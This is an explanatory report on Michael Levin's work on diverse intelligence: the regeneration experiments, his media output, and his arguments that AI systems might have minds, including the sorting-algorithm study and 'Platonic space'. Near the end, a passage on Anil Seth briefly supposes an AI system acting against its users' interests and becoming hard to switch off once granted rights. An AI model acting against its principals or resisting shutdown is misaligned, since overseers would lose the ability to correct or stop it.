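# Michael Levin's Podcasts and Blog and the Debate about AI Minds

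## Who is Michael Levin, and what does he mean by diverse intelligence?

Michael Levin is a developmental biologist at Tufts University in Massachusetts who studies how cells cooperate to build and repair bodies. He regards that cooperation as a form of intelligence, and he argues that minds vary in degree and can exist in many materials besides the human brain. His argument grew out of work on frogs and flatworms. He has since brought it to a wide audience through podcast interviews and a blog, and from there into the debate about whether AI systems have minds.

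According to the profile accompanying his conference talk *Collective Intelligence of the Agential Material of Life*, Levin has bachelor's degrees in computer science and in biology, and a doctorate from Harvard, where he studied how embryos develop differences between their left and right sides. He is now Vannevar Bush Distinguished Professor of Biology at Tufts and associate faculty at Harvard's Wyss Institute, a centre for biologically inspired engineering. He has published more than 430 papers.

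Levin supported himself at school by writing code, according to Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems*. When he learned as an undergraduate that all cells have channels in their membranes that respond to voltage, he thought of transistors. He has spent much of his career testing the idea that ordinary cells might use such switches to store and process information much as nerve cells do, only more slowly.

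He also directs the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts, which studies how bodies develop and regain their shape. The Paul G. Allen Frontiers Group, a science funder named after the Microsoft co-founder, pays for the programme behind the centre. That programme supported the flatworm study described below (Tufts Now, *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms’ regenerative body plan after injury*, 2017). Kelly McLaughlin's group, another laboratory at the centre, has followed up one of Levin's best-known results.

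### Tadpoles that repair their faces

Morphogenesis is the building and repair of bodily shape. Most biologists treat it as a process that runs only forwards, in which each cell follows local chemical rules and nothing compares the resulting body with a target. On that view, a tadpole's eyes, nostrils and jaws move by set amounts as the animal grows, so an eye that starts in the wrong place should end up in the wrong place.

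In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, working with Levin, tested this in the African clawed frog. The team disabled a pump in the cells of early embryos, which changed the cells' membrane voltage, acidity and gene activity. The embryos grew into tadpoles with a wide range of facial defects, and the researchers measured how the tadpoles' faces changed shape as they grew. Reviewing the study in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019) point out that some of the defects corrected themselves before metamorphosis.

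Retellings of the tadpole result tend to be bolder than Levin's paper. In Scientific American, tadpoles with eyes, nostrils and mouths "in all the wrong places" correct the arrangement as they turn into frogs. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) writes more cautiously that the animals become "largely normal frogs", and that their organs take unusual routes, sometimes overshoot and come back, and stop when they reach the right position.

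McLaughlin's laboratory has since tested the limits of this ability. Pinet and colleagues deformed tadpole faces in four ways. With thioridazine, an antipsychotic drug, more than 60 percent of the animals had severely malformed facial cartilage at an early stage, but only 13 percent did a few stages later. Defects from alcohol and from a gene-blocking molecule also improved. Defects from the fourth treatment, the drug ICI 118,551, did not improve. At every stage, at least 90 percent of the animals had severely malformed or missing cartilage, which suggests that tadpoles at this age can reshape a part but cannot make a missing one. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, found that defects caused by ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, also persisted or grew worse.

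Levin infers from the 2012 result a feedback loop in which the tissue stores a target, measures its distance from it, and acts to reduce the difference. In *Bioelectric networks* (2023), he describes the organs as finding their way to one destination from several starting points. The data rule out a fixed list of movements, but they don't show where a target is stored or that there is a single one for the whole face. Pinet and colleagues saw that a tadpole with two misshapen eyes could repair one and leave the other. That would be odd if the face followed a single plan, though a single plan carried out unreliably might produce the same result.

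### Flatworms that regrow two heads

Turning a thermostat's dial changes the target temperature without changing the feedback loop. If tissue works in a similar way, an experimenter should be able to change its target and leave the machinery alone. The flatworm experiment is Levin's main evidence that this can happen. A fragment of a planarian flatworm normally regrows whatever it lacks and then stops.

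In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut off the heads and tails of worms and kept the middle pieces in octanol for three days. Octanol blocks gap junctions, the small pores through which neighbouring cells share electrical signals. The team then moved the pieces to plain spring water and examined them three weeks after the cut. Of nearly 600 fragments, 25 percent had grown a head at each end and 72 percent looked normal. The few others had no eyes.

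The team next cut the heads off 100 of the two-headed worms, again in plain water. All of them regrew two heads, although octanol washes out of the tissue within a day. Néstor Oviedo and colleagues had already reported that persistence, as the 2016 review *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* notes. The new finding was that when Durant and colleagues recut 155 of the treated worms that looked normal, 23 percent grew two heads. Before the cut, these worms had matched untreated ones in every head and tail gene the team examined and in the distribution of their dividing stem cells. However, a voltage-sensitive dye showed an extra patch near the tail with the electrical state typical of a head.

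A second drug, which pushes the voltage the other way, returned 34 percent of recut two-headed worms to a single head, and those worms continued to regrow with one head through at least four more rounds of cutting. So the electrical state helps determine how many heads the worms grow.

Levin often stresses that all this happens without any change to the worms' genes. His claim is about DNA sequence, since gene activity plainly changes when a head grows where a tail should be. Durant and colleagues did not sequence the worms' DNA; they relied on earlier work that found no mutations from octanol. The reversal supports their view that the DNA was unchanged, because a drug that shifts voltage would be unlikely to undo a mutation.

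It is harder to say what the worms have stored. Levin describes the normal-looking worm as carrying a false memory, a record that "a correct worm should have 2 heads", which lies dormant until the worm is injured. Durant and colleagues offer a less vivid model. In an ordinary worm, a signal running from front to back prevents chance from affecting regeneration. Octanol breaks that signal, and afterwards the head-building and tail-building programmes compete at the rear wound, where a head forms about a quarter of the time. On this account the worm has lost an instruction and need not have gained a wrong one. Either way, "memory" is a fair word for a lasting bodily state that experimenters can write and rewrite. Calling it a memory *of* a two-headed body is a further claim, which the 23 percent rate doesn't require. The dye also reaches only the outermost layers of cells, and the team allows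 that undiscovered genes or other chemical controls may play a part.

### Intelligence without a brain

Diverse intelligence is the study of problem-solving and goal-seeking in any system, whether cell, animal, machine or hybrid, on one continuous scale. Levin claims that tadpole tissue and a rat in a maze both do the same kind of problem-solving, to different degrees. *Starter Pack* (Levin, 2023), his list of introductory reading, groups the subject with philosophy of mind, artificial life and robotics, separately from his medical work.

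Levin uses "goal" as control engineers do, to mean a state that a system spends energy to reach, and to regain when something disturbs it. He defines intelligence as skill in moving through a space of possibilities towards preferred regions without getting stuck. A dog that wants food on the far side of a fence shows some intelligence if it walks away from the food to get round the fence. The space need not be physical. When flatworms are placed in barium, which blocks the potassium channels their cells depend on, their heads burst, and they then regrow heads that barium does not harm. The cells do this by adjusting a small number of their genes, even though their ancestors would not have encountered barium. Levin treats this as problem-solving in the space of gene activity. He also mentions the simpler possibility that the cells respond to barium as a familiar kind of over-excitation and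 reuse an old remedy. He would count that as intelligence too, because the cells would be generalising.

His framework for such cases is TAME, short for Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere. It starts from the view that no sharp line separates real cognition from "just physics", and that researchers have to find out how much mind a system has by experiment, whatever it is made of and whether it evolved or was built. They try different ways of dealing with the system and see which gives the most prediction and control for the least effort. This develops the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Some attributions fail the test. For example, supposing that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold doesn't help anyone predict or control it, so there is no reason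 under TAME to credit it with that knowledge.

Levin's case against sharp lines rests on gradual change. Every animal descends from single cells, each of us began as one, and engineers can now build hybrids with almost any proportion of living tissue to machinery. Levin asks where along such a series "true" preferences could suddenly begin. This is a good argument against anyone who claims to know the exact point, but a weaker reason to think that even the simplest things in the series have preferences, because a property can fade gradually to nothing. Day turns into night without a sharp boundary, for example, yet there is no daylight at midnight. Levin writes that biologists can explore his hypotheses about bioelectricity without accepting the "minds everywhere" commitments.

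### From thermostat to person

TAME arranges systems by the kind of intervention that works best on them, along what this report will call the persuadability spectrum. Levin puts a mechanical clock at one end, because only changes to its parts will alter what it does. People are at the other end, because a sentence can change the course of a person's life. The closer a system is to the human end, the less someone needs to know about how it works inside to change its behavior. Humans, for example, trained animals for thousands of years without knowing how brains work.

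Levin's cognitive light cone is the size, in space and time, of the largest goal a system can pursue. He borrows the term from relativity, where a light cone contains the events that a given point can affect. The cognitive light cone doesn't measure how far a system can sense. A radio telescope, for example, picks up signals from distant galaxies but pursues no goal there.

| System | What works best to change its behaviour | Largest goal it can pursue |
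|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Resetting the dial | One temperature, in one room, now |
| Cell | Signals that shift its internal set points; possibly training | Its own chemistry and its immediate surroundings, over a short time |
| Dog | Rewards and punishments | Food, safety and company nearby, over a modest stretch of time |
| Person | Reasons | The state of the planet after the person's own death |

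The cell's row is the most debatable, because Levin marks simple feedback circuits, animals and people on his own chart, but a cell's place between the thermostat and the dog has to be inferred from his other remarks. He treats a cell's ability to hold itself steady as the smallest unit of agency, and he says that microbes have little memory and follow local gradients. Learning might move cells closer to the dog. Computer models of gene networks, the sets of genes that switch one another on and off, show associative learning of the sort Pavlov found in dogs. When Levin published the framework in 2022, the prediction that living tissue can learn to build a particular shape through reward and punishment was still untested.

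The flatworms fit the same scheme. Researchers who see regeneration as clockwork will look for genes to rewire, while those who see it as closer to a thermostat will look for a set point to change. Levin's group found a drug treatment that acts like a change of set point. The best argument for his approach is that it led to an experiment others had not thought to run. The result supports placing tissue one step beyond the clock, at the thermostat, but no further.

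Cells can also combine their cognitive light cones. A single cell regulates only its own state, but tissue whose cells share electrical signals can pursue a goal as large as building a limb or a face, which no cell could represent alone. According to Levin, this is how small agents evolved into larger ones, long before brains existed.

### Intelligence and consciousness

None of these measures concerns consciousness, the fact that there is something it feels like to be a person and perhaps a dog. Levin defines cognition by its function, as the processing that comes between perception and action. By that definition, a system could solve problems well and feel nothing. For most of the paper, he sets aside the "hard problem", the question of why any physical process should come with experience. He thinks, though, that sentience is closely connected to the pursuit of goals, and that outside observers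 can study only some aspects of it.

His vocabulary makes the distinction easy to overlook. Levin writes that cells find one another's stress signals "unpleasant" and pass on their "unhappiness", and he objects to putting quotation marks around mental words because he sees only differences of degree between a cell's version and ours. He defines stress as a system's response to its distance from a set point. A thermostat in a cold room meets a minimal version of that definition, but most people would not conclude that it suffers.

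## How does Levin reach the public, and how has his message changed?

Levin often explains his ideas in long recorded conversations. Levin Lab's *Presentations*, a running list of his audio and video interviews, has 167 entries from January 2017 to 10 March 2026. The table below shows the number of entries for each year, how many have "AI" or "artificial" in the title, and how many have "Platonic". Levin uses "Platonic space" to mean a non-physical space of patterns, including kinds of mind, that he thinks bodies and machines give access to.

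| Year | Entries | "AI" or "artificial" in title | "Platonic" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 | 3 (one a year) | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2021 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 38 | 5 | 2 |
| 2025 | 47 | 5 | 5 |
| 2026, to 10 March | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The 2025 figure is slightly too high. It should be 43, because three entries are excerpts from conversations with the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup and Levin Lab entered another interview twice. However, the lab lists lectures separately, with entries up to May 2026, so Levin speaks in public more often than the table suggests. Many of the interviews also go to the same listeners. Eight entries are with Curt Jaimungal, who hosts the podcast Theories of Everything, and five are full conversations with Kastrup. The lab gives dates and running times but no audience figures, so its list doesn't show how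 many people hear him.

The number of interviews more than tripled in 2022. Most of the increase came before Levin's first appearance on the well-known interview podcast hosted by Lex Fridman, an AI researcher. That episode came out on 1 October, after 23 of the year's 27 entries.

The subjects also widened. The 11 titles up to the end of 2020 are mostly about regrowing limbs, cell signalling, cancer and xenobots, the small self-propelled bodies that Levin's group makes from frog skin cells. None contains the word "mind", "consciousness" or "intelligence". By 2025, hosts were advertising alien intelligence, undetected minds and minds before biology. AI appears in 12 of the 91 titles since the start of 2024, compared with 3 of the 76 before. That is still only about one in eight, and a title may reflect what the host hopes will attract listeners.

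### Four interviews compared

The conversations are better evidence. In February 2021 the physicist Sean Carroll began his Mindscape podcast episode *Michael Levin on Growth, Form, Information, and the Self* with the tadpoles that repair their faces. The outline of Lex Fridman's first interview, *Michael Levin* (2022), starts with embryos and xenobots. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin* (2025) opens with the question of how minds arise in the physical world. In January 2026 Levin spoke to Tim Ferriss, whose podcast often deals with health and performance.

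| Interview | Length | Main subjects | Time given to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll, February 2021 | About 1 h 20 min | How bodies form, flatworms, how cells join into a larger self | The last 11 minutes, shared with robots and cyborgs |
| Lex Fridman Podcast, October 2022 | 3 h | Embryos, xenobots, flatworms, unconventional cognition | None of the 19 headings |
| Lex Fridman Podcast, November 2025 | 3 h 18 min | Minds in general, Platonic space, sorting algorithms | About 18 minutes, in three places |
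| Ferriss, January 2026 | 1 h 39 min | Medicine and ageing, then minds and Platonic space | Two paragraphs on language models, and some passing remarks |

Discussion of minds of every kind has taken up more time in these conversations, but AI has not come to dominate them. Its share was largest in 2021, when most of the passage on AI was about mixtures of living tissue and machinery.

The two Fridman interviews show this best because they have the same host. In 2022, headings about embryos, regeneration, cancer and building organisms cover about 84 minutes. In 2025, the comparable headings cover about 17. The later interview has 46 unbroken minutes on Platonic space, followed by 26 on sorting algorithms, which are short programs that put numbers in order. Levin reports behaviour in them that nobody programmed. The headings are only a rough guide, because cells and medicine come up throughout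 the 2025 interview.

The host makes a difference too. Ferriss had come to the subject through medicine, and when he spoke with Levin two months after the second Fridman episode, they discussed birth defects, cancer and ageing at length before they reached Platonic space. They began with Robert Becker's *The Body Electric*, a book about electricity in living things that Levin had found in a Vancouver bookshop in 1986. Ferriss knew Levin's work from a TED talk sent to him by Adam Goldstein, now at the AI company Softmax. Still, Levin went much further with Ferriss than he had with Carroll, saying that cognition came before life and is wider than life. *Michael Levin*, a written interview from Thought Economics, starts with the same reversal of the usual order.

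One example shows how the newer ideas grew out of the older ones. Levin told Carroll that evolution supplies cells with parts that work like transistors, and that circuits made from such parts can carry out logic. He said the rules of logic are not in the parts, so "you could ask where the laws of computation live." He called this an interesting question and went back to electrical signals in tissue. In 2025 he gave Fridman's listeners the same example and asked the same question, but this time he answered that the rules belong to a structured space outside physics, which he said also contains minds.

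Levin was already willing to credit machines with minds in 2022. In his interview with Fridman that year, he discussed the film *Ex Machina*, in which a character cuts himself to find out whether he is a machine. Levin said that if he opened himself up and found cogs, he would conclude that "cogs can have true cognition." He had been more reserved in his earlier conversation with Carroll, when he asked whether AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, really cares about winning, and left the question open.

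### Why he says more now

Levin says his public statements have changed more than his views. He told Fridman that he had been thinking about Platonic space for over 30 years and had kept quiet about it because he could not test it. He described a mental "knob" that sets how many of his strange ideas he shares in public, and said he turns it up every few years as the laboratory work advances.

The transistor example supports this account, since the question was already there in 2021. His dates are a little off. In November 2025 he said he had never talked about Platonic space until about a year before, but Levin Lab lists an interview from April 2024 with "Platonic Realms" in its title. More importantly, Levin alone decides when an idea is testable enough to mention. Listeners who hear a new claim from him know that he now considers it useful for research, which supports the claim less than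 experimental evidence would.

He also adapts to his listeners. He told Fridman that he stresses engineering when he speaks to bioengineers and geneticists, because they do not want to hear about psychoanalysis. He advised young scientists to keep two separate regions of the mind. They should use one to decide how to present an idea, what to leave out, and whether to wait two years before publishing, and in the other they should ignore what anyone else will think. He told Ferriss that he rarely brings up consciousness for a "practical sort of strategic reason": it had taken him 20 years to get people to accept even his claims about problem-solving. The interviews are therefore a good record of what Levin was willing to say at the time, though he may have come to believe it earlier.

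### His own channels

Levin also reaches the public through his own blog, which was running by 2023, when he wrote his *Starter Pack*. RSS Parrot's *Forms of life, forms of mind*, an automatic relay of the blog's feed, carries the blog's full title and describes its subject as the science and philosophy of embodied minds. Levinese's *Corpus*, an online archive of his work, lists 349 blog items and 364 papers, but these figures are rough because the archive is missing some of his papers.

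Some posts explain the lab's research. A February 2025 post describes two ways cells come to act as a group. In the first, a misplaced cell leaks stress molecules. Its neighbours respond as if the stress were their own and change more readily, which lets the misplaced cell move past them. In the second, signals pass between cells through gap junctions with no mark of their origin, so a cell cannot distinguish its own record of events from its neighbour's. Other posts offer advice to students, and at least one is built around a science-fiction story.

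Levin told Ferriss that he says things on the blog that he would not put on the lab's website, which holds the papers, software and data. Where a claim appears is therefore a useful first sign of how firmly he stands behind it. But the blog also explains published experiments, and Levin has set out his ideas about Platonic space in a paper, "Ingressing Minds", as well as in posts, so readers still need to check whether an experiment supports each claim.

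The blog also hosts an online symposium on Platonic space. Levin had found papers by machine-learning researchers on a "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that different AI models come to represent the world in similar ways. He planned an afternoon of three talks, but he told Fridman that the people he invited kept recommending others who shared the interest and had found no audience for it. The symposium became a series of weekly talks, followed by a written discussion online. Levin expected about 15 talks when he spoke to Fridman, and by the Ferriss interview he counted about 26 contributors. The interest was more common than he had supposed, but because contributors were recruited through one another's recommendations, their number is a poor guide to opinion among scientists generally. Levin told Fridman that very few scientists like the view that the mind is something non-physical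 acting through the brain.

Levin's own podcast, Thoughtforms Life, is less polished than the shows on which he is a guest. He describes it as an exploration of biology, cognition and emergence, and one episode is an hour-long talk comparing how living things and present-day technology process information. Many other episodes are working conversations. In one, he spends 25 minutes with the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, following up a talk Shanahan gave at Levin's centre. In another, he and the mathematician David Spivak spend about an hour discussing goals and the difference between mathematical and physical constants. In February 2026, the podcast released the third group discussion among symposium contributors, which lasts an hour and 44 minutes. Levin began recording such meetings five or six years ago so that outsiders could listen in. Listeners can hear colleagues question him in more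 technical detail than in a general interview.

He also writes for magazines. In 2020 he and Daniel Dennett published "Cognition All the Way Down" in Aeon. ACM's *Michael Levin*, a conference speaker page, recommends two later essays from Noema, one about why people fear AI and other unfamiliar intelligences.

### How he presents his ideas

Levin reuses his examples. At least seven of those he gave Fridman in November 2025 came up again with Ferriss in January. In one, he points out that the law makes people adults at 18 although nothing special happens on that birthday, and that car rental companies, which look at accident statistics, prefer 25. In another, he says that cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, which helps them avoid predators because both numbers are prime, and that only a mathematician can explain why they are prime. He also retells a story, loosely based on one by Arthur C.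 Clarke, about dense creatures from the Earth's core who see people as brief swirls in a thin gas and refuse to believe that a swirl could think.

These examples make abstract claims easy to remember and repeat. Retelling can also remove important detail, as it has with the flatworms. In 2021 Levin told Carroll that some treated worms look normal but "toss a coin" each time someone cuts them, and that the coin is biased. That agrees with the published experiment. He told Ferriss that the cells consult a memory that says two heads and then build two heads. This version leaves out chance and makes the memory seem much more definite than the data show. He was more careful about the tadpoles, telling Ferriss that they become "a pretty normal frog".

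Levin often qualifies his claims. He told Ferriss that "almost nobody else" accepts his view that formal models fail to capture everything even simple machines do. He called his ideas about consciousness conjecture, and said that most of what he says is probably wrong in some important way. He told Fridman which of his statements about Platonic space he holds firmly and which are guesses to guide experiments. Warnings about particular claims are more helpful than general ones, because a general admission of error doesn't help listeners decide what to doubt.

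Long interviews also take him into subjects where he has little evidence. When Ferriss asked about acupuncture, Levin said he did not know the clinical trial data but was certain there was something powerful in the practice, based on his own treatment and on patients he had seen at a clinic in Boston. He also said that an attempt to study acupuncture in frogs in about 2006 had not worked. He was open about all of this, but a listener could easily give his opinion the same weight as his results on regeneration.

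Levin seems to be interested in communication itself. In August 2023 he gave a 38-minute interview titled "Communicating New Ideas", according to Levin Lab. He also replies to the public in writing, including in Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which covers the lab's methods, the complaint that xenobots are unnatural, and what worries him about these technologies. Some people who email him want to know about growing extra body parts, and others are angry. He told Fridman that some of his hate mail comes from people who liked what he said about the majesty of life until he extended it to machines.

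## What does he tell these audiences about AI minds, and do the arguments hold?

Levin gets hate mail for his views on machines, which he has set out most fully in three essays for Noema, two from 2024 and one from March 2025. In interviews he also discusses his experiments with sorting programs and his theory of Platonic space. He says little about any particular AI system and mostly argues against the usual reasons for ruling out AI minds.

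### Embryos, cyborgs and "mere machines"

Levin opens *The Space Of Possible Minds* (2024) by describing children in terms that also fit AI, as networked problem-solvers that make things up, take on personas and sometimes turn on their makers. He then applies his argument from gradual change to AI: neither a growing embryo nor a series of cyborgs has a point where mind begins. Some people already live with insulin pumps or cochlear implants, and anyone who says that living things can have minds and machines can't will have to classify a being that is half living and half machine. Levin thinks there is no principled way to do this, so calling an AI a "mere machine" doesn't settle any question about its mind.

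He calls the human failure to recognise minds in unfamiliar bodies "mind-blindness". In his 2025 essay *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he compares it to the time before the theory of electromagnetism, when people knew of a few parts of one spectrum and took them for separate things.

When Fridman objected that conversation needs categories, Levin agreed that they are useful for setting details aside, as long as nobody forgets the details. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, he also said he does not deny that babies and adults differ. So he accepts that the two ends of a continuum can be very different. To extend his argument to AI, he needs to show that a mind can exist without living tissue, and his two examples don't show this. An embryo is alive at every stage, so it shows only that a mind can arise gradually in living tissue. The series of cyborgs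 removes the living tissue, but nobody has carried it through to the end, and whether a mind would survive the last replacement is the question in dispute.

Levin lists differences between bodies and today's AI. A body consists of molecular networks, cells and organs that each pursue their own goals, while current AI has a flat design built from reliable parts with little agency. Living things reinterpret their memories to suit the present, while computers preserve theirs unchanged. He sees no reason why engineers could not build the features of living things into other materials. Some opponents retreat to the claim that only the machines built so far are unlike life. He largely agrees, but warns that such claims will soon be out of date. His argument therefore works against people who say that an AI has no mind because it is a machine, but not against those who name a feature that minds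 need and show that a given AI lacks it.

Levin says he meets resistance both from mechanists, who explain life through its chemistry, and from organicists, who hold that an organism is more than its parts. The biologist Johannes Jaeger, one of his critics, wrote a blog post called "Why TAME is lame". *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024) calls that post caustic and raises a related complaint, that organicists never denied that organisms contain mechanisms. They say the mechanisms belong to larger living processes. Organicists can therefore accept cyborgs as living things with extra mechanisms attached.

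Another common objection is that language models shuffle symbols without understanding them. Levin replies that toddlers babble, copy patterns and talk about things they have never experienced, and that adults believe most things because other people told them. This fairly answers anyone who treats an AI's confabulations as proof that it understands nothing. But toddlers come to understand while handling objects and wanting things, so a language model that resembles a toddler at one stage may not go on to develop understanding.

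### Which mistake is worse?

If nobody can say exactly where minds are, people will make mistakes in both directions. They may bond with objects that only seem to have minds, which Levin calls "objectophelia". The opposite mistake is to "only love your own kind". He thinks this is worse, because people have so often used trivial differences to decide that others do not really suffer. He wants a future of "synthbiosis", in which very different kinds of beings, evolved and engineered, benefit one another.

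He discussed this with Nora Belrose, head of interpretability research at EleutherAI, a non-profit that does open-source AI research, in *Conversation 1 with Nora Belrose* on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast. Belrose had started from the same worry, that people would build AIs able to suffer and treat them as slaves. When she tried to work out what humans would owe such systems, she kept reaching conclusions she found absurd, so she began to suspect that digital programs are not sentient. She now thinks of sentience as a way of being irreversibly affected by the world.

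Belrose argued that hurting a real pig is bad partly because no one can take it back, whereas someone who hurt a simulated pig could undo the act perfectly by wiping the records and restoring the program to its earlier state. Levin answered that if the pig suffered, restoring its body would not change the fact that it had. Belrose said she would return to this objection but never directly did. Levin's argument is stronger, because a drug that erased a patient's memory of painful surgery would not have made the surgery painless. His answer assumes that the simulated pig felt something, which Belrose doubts. But she offered the reset as a reason for that doubt, so she can't use the doubt to defend the reset argument.

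Levin had more trouble answering her argument from copying. If a program can be happy, someone could find the happiest one and run identical copies on every available computer. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, would have to fill the universe with copies, and anyone else would still have to decide whether a thousand of them count as one mind or a thousand. Levin said breeders could do much the same with rats whose pleasure centres fire constantly. Belrose replied that each rat would have its own memories and would get used to the pleasure in its own way. Levin conceded that not even two bacteria are identical, and said several times that he needed to think more about copying. The puzzle is real, but it shows only that such minds would be hard to count, and an exact duplicate of a person would raise the same problem.

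By the end, Levin and Belrose agreed that intelligence and consciousness do not always occur together, and that what happens to a sentient being must be able to change it. Levin said that any sentience in these systems would exist despite the algorithm. They still disagreed about simulations. Belrose thinks the predictability of digital computers makes a simulated thing different in kind from a physical one. Levin suspects it does not, but said he could not rule out her view and had no experiment that bears on it.

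Belrose compared her position to that of Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Levin's continuum doesn't refute this view, known as biological naturalism, because a property that depends on life could come in degrees, and a cyborg still has living parts. Seth also gives more weight than Levin to the mistake of seeing minds where there are none. Companies can exploit people who believe that their AI companions have feelings, and people who grant AI systems rights may be unable to switch off a system that acts against their interests.

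Levin's historical examples are of people underestimating the minds of other humans and animals, so they don't show which error people are more likely to make with machines. Chatbots talk like people, which encourages users to overestimate their minds. Seth recalls Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was conscious. Levin may still be right about which error would do more harm, since engineers could produce artificial minds in enormous numbers.

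### A list of numbers that sorts itself

Levin's main evidence that machines do more than their programs specify comes from a computer experiment. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, took three textbook methods for putting numbers in order. Normally one program inspects the list and moves the numbers about. The team gave each number, or "cell", its own rule to follow instead:

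- A Bubble cell swaps with either neighbour if the two are in the wrong order.
- An Insertion cell waits until everything to its left is in order, then swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger.
- A Selection cell aims for the leftmost place and swaps directly with the number there if that number is larger. If it is smaller, the cell aims one place further right.

The team ran each experiment 100 times, mostly with lists of 100 numbers. Some lists contained "frozen" cells that could not move themselves, and others mixed cells that followed different rules. Two results surprised the team. Cells with the same rule tended to gather partway through the sorting, although no rule refers to any other cell's rule. Lists also sometimes became less orderly before improving, which the team called "delayed gratification".

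Both effects appear with only six numbers. In the run below, B marks a Bubble cell and S marks a Selection cell. The cells could have moved in other orders.

| Move | List afterwards | Neighbouring pairs in order (of 5) | Neighbouring pairs with the same rule (of 5) | Pairs anywhere in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5B 6S 3B 2S 1B 4S | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 swaps with 5, then 4 with 6 | 2S 4S 3B 5B 1B 6S | 3 | 3 | 5 |
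| 1 passes 5 and 3 | 2S 4S 1B 3B 5B 6S | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 passes 4 | 2S 1B 4S 3B 5B 6S | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 passes 2 | 1B 2S 4S 3B 5B 6S | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 passes 4 | 1B 2S 3B 4S 5B 6S | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The clusters form because Selection cells can jump. The 2 and the 4 reach the left side early, and the slower Bubble cells collect behind them. Once the Bubble cells catch up, the clusters break apart.

Zhang and colleagues themselves proposed that differences in speed could explain the clustering. Lists with only Selection cells needed about 1,100 swaps, while lists of either other kind needed nearly 2,500. When the team allowed repeated numbers, so that cells with the same rule could stay together in a sorted list, the clusters lasted to the end in both mixtures that paired Selection with another rule.

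The effect was also modest. About half of all neighbours share a rule by chance. In mixtures of Bubble and Selection, the share peaked at 72 percent, compared with 65 percent in control runs where both labels stood for the same rule. The peaks were 69 against 57 percent for Selection and Insertion, and 65 against 61 percent for Bubble and Insertion. Speed explains the Bubble and Insertion result less well, because those two rules need similar numbers of swaps. But Insertion cells wait for the cells to their left, so the two types move at different times.

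The delayed gratification depends on how the experimenter measures order. In the third row of the table, only the 4 and the 1 are neighbours in the wrong order, so the rules permit only one swap. That swap reduces the number of neighbouring pairs in order from four to three, and the team's measure of order, which also looks at neighbours, falls too. But across all pairs in the list, not just neighbours, the swap reduces the number in the wrong order from three to two. Every swap by a Bubble or Insertion cell removes exactly one wrongly ordered pair, with or without frozen cells, so by this measure a list of those cells never becomes less ordered.

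Zhang and colleagues point out that Bubble sort lists backtracked more when they contained frozen cells. The index of delayed gratification rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. But about two-thirds of the higher figure was already present without any frozen cells. The more solid finding is that damaged lists ended up closer to sorted when each number followed its own rule than when one program controlled them all.

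The podcaster Brett Hall criticised the work in *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3* (2026). A listener who posts as vladiim took up the criticism in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, arguing that once each number acts for itself, Levin is no longer studying the familiar algorithm. Researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. The objection holds for the clustering. Levin told Belrose that people had studied sorting algorithms for 60 or 80 years without seeing it, but it could not have appeared in the classic versions, which have no mixed lists. The objection applies less to the backtracking, which Zhang and colleagues also measured in the traditional versions.

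### From sorting to language models

Zhang and colleagues write that "there is no magic here" and that everything the lists do follows from the rules. Levin made a bolder claim to Belrose, saying he had first called the clustering a side quest but now thought of it as an intrinsic motivation. He uses "goal" to mean something a system regains after a disturbance, so an experimenter could test for one by scattering a cluster halfway through a run and checking whether it re-forms faster than speed alone would predict. Zhang and colleagues report no such test. In lists without repeated numbers, sorting pulls the clusters apart and they do not re-form.

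Levin argues that if six lines of code can surprise their users, nobody should be certain that a language model isn't also doing something nobody has thought to look for, though he adds that it might be something very small. This is a sound reason to investigate, but it isn't a reason to expect a mind, because all sorts of processes have unplanned side effects. Language models also need the argument less than sorting programs do. Engineers train them on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so unplanned behaviour is to be expected. The sorting study doesn't help to answer the more important question of whether any of that behaviour amounts to a goal.

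### Minds from Platonic space

Levin thinks the sorting results point to something larger. He posted the first version of *Ingressing Minds* (2025) in February of that year, and the journal Philosophies published a revised *Ingressing Minds* (2026) in September. He gives a shorter version in *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, a summary for a conference:

1. Anyone who keeps asking why the world is as it is eventually reaches mathematical facts, such as the value of the number e (about 2.718). No change to the physical world could alter these facts, yet they affect what happens in it.
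2. Mathematicians study the patterns in this realm that never change. Others may be active, and some of these may be goals, habits or kinds of mind.
3. A mind is related to a body as mathematics is related to physics. Patterns enter the physical world, or "ingress", through whatever body suits them.
4. Consciousness is the view from that realm into the physical world. People are therefore patterns that have bodies, and engineers who build robots or AI, like parents, make an "interface" for a mind without making the mind.

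Levin told his co-author David Resnik, in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation with David Resnik 1*, that he had long hesitated over the word "Platonic" because of what it leads people to assume. Some listeners call the idea "woo". Levin answers, in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion 1 with Katrina Schleisman and David Burke*, that mathematics already contains facts that nothing in this universe determines.

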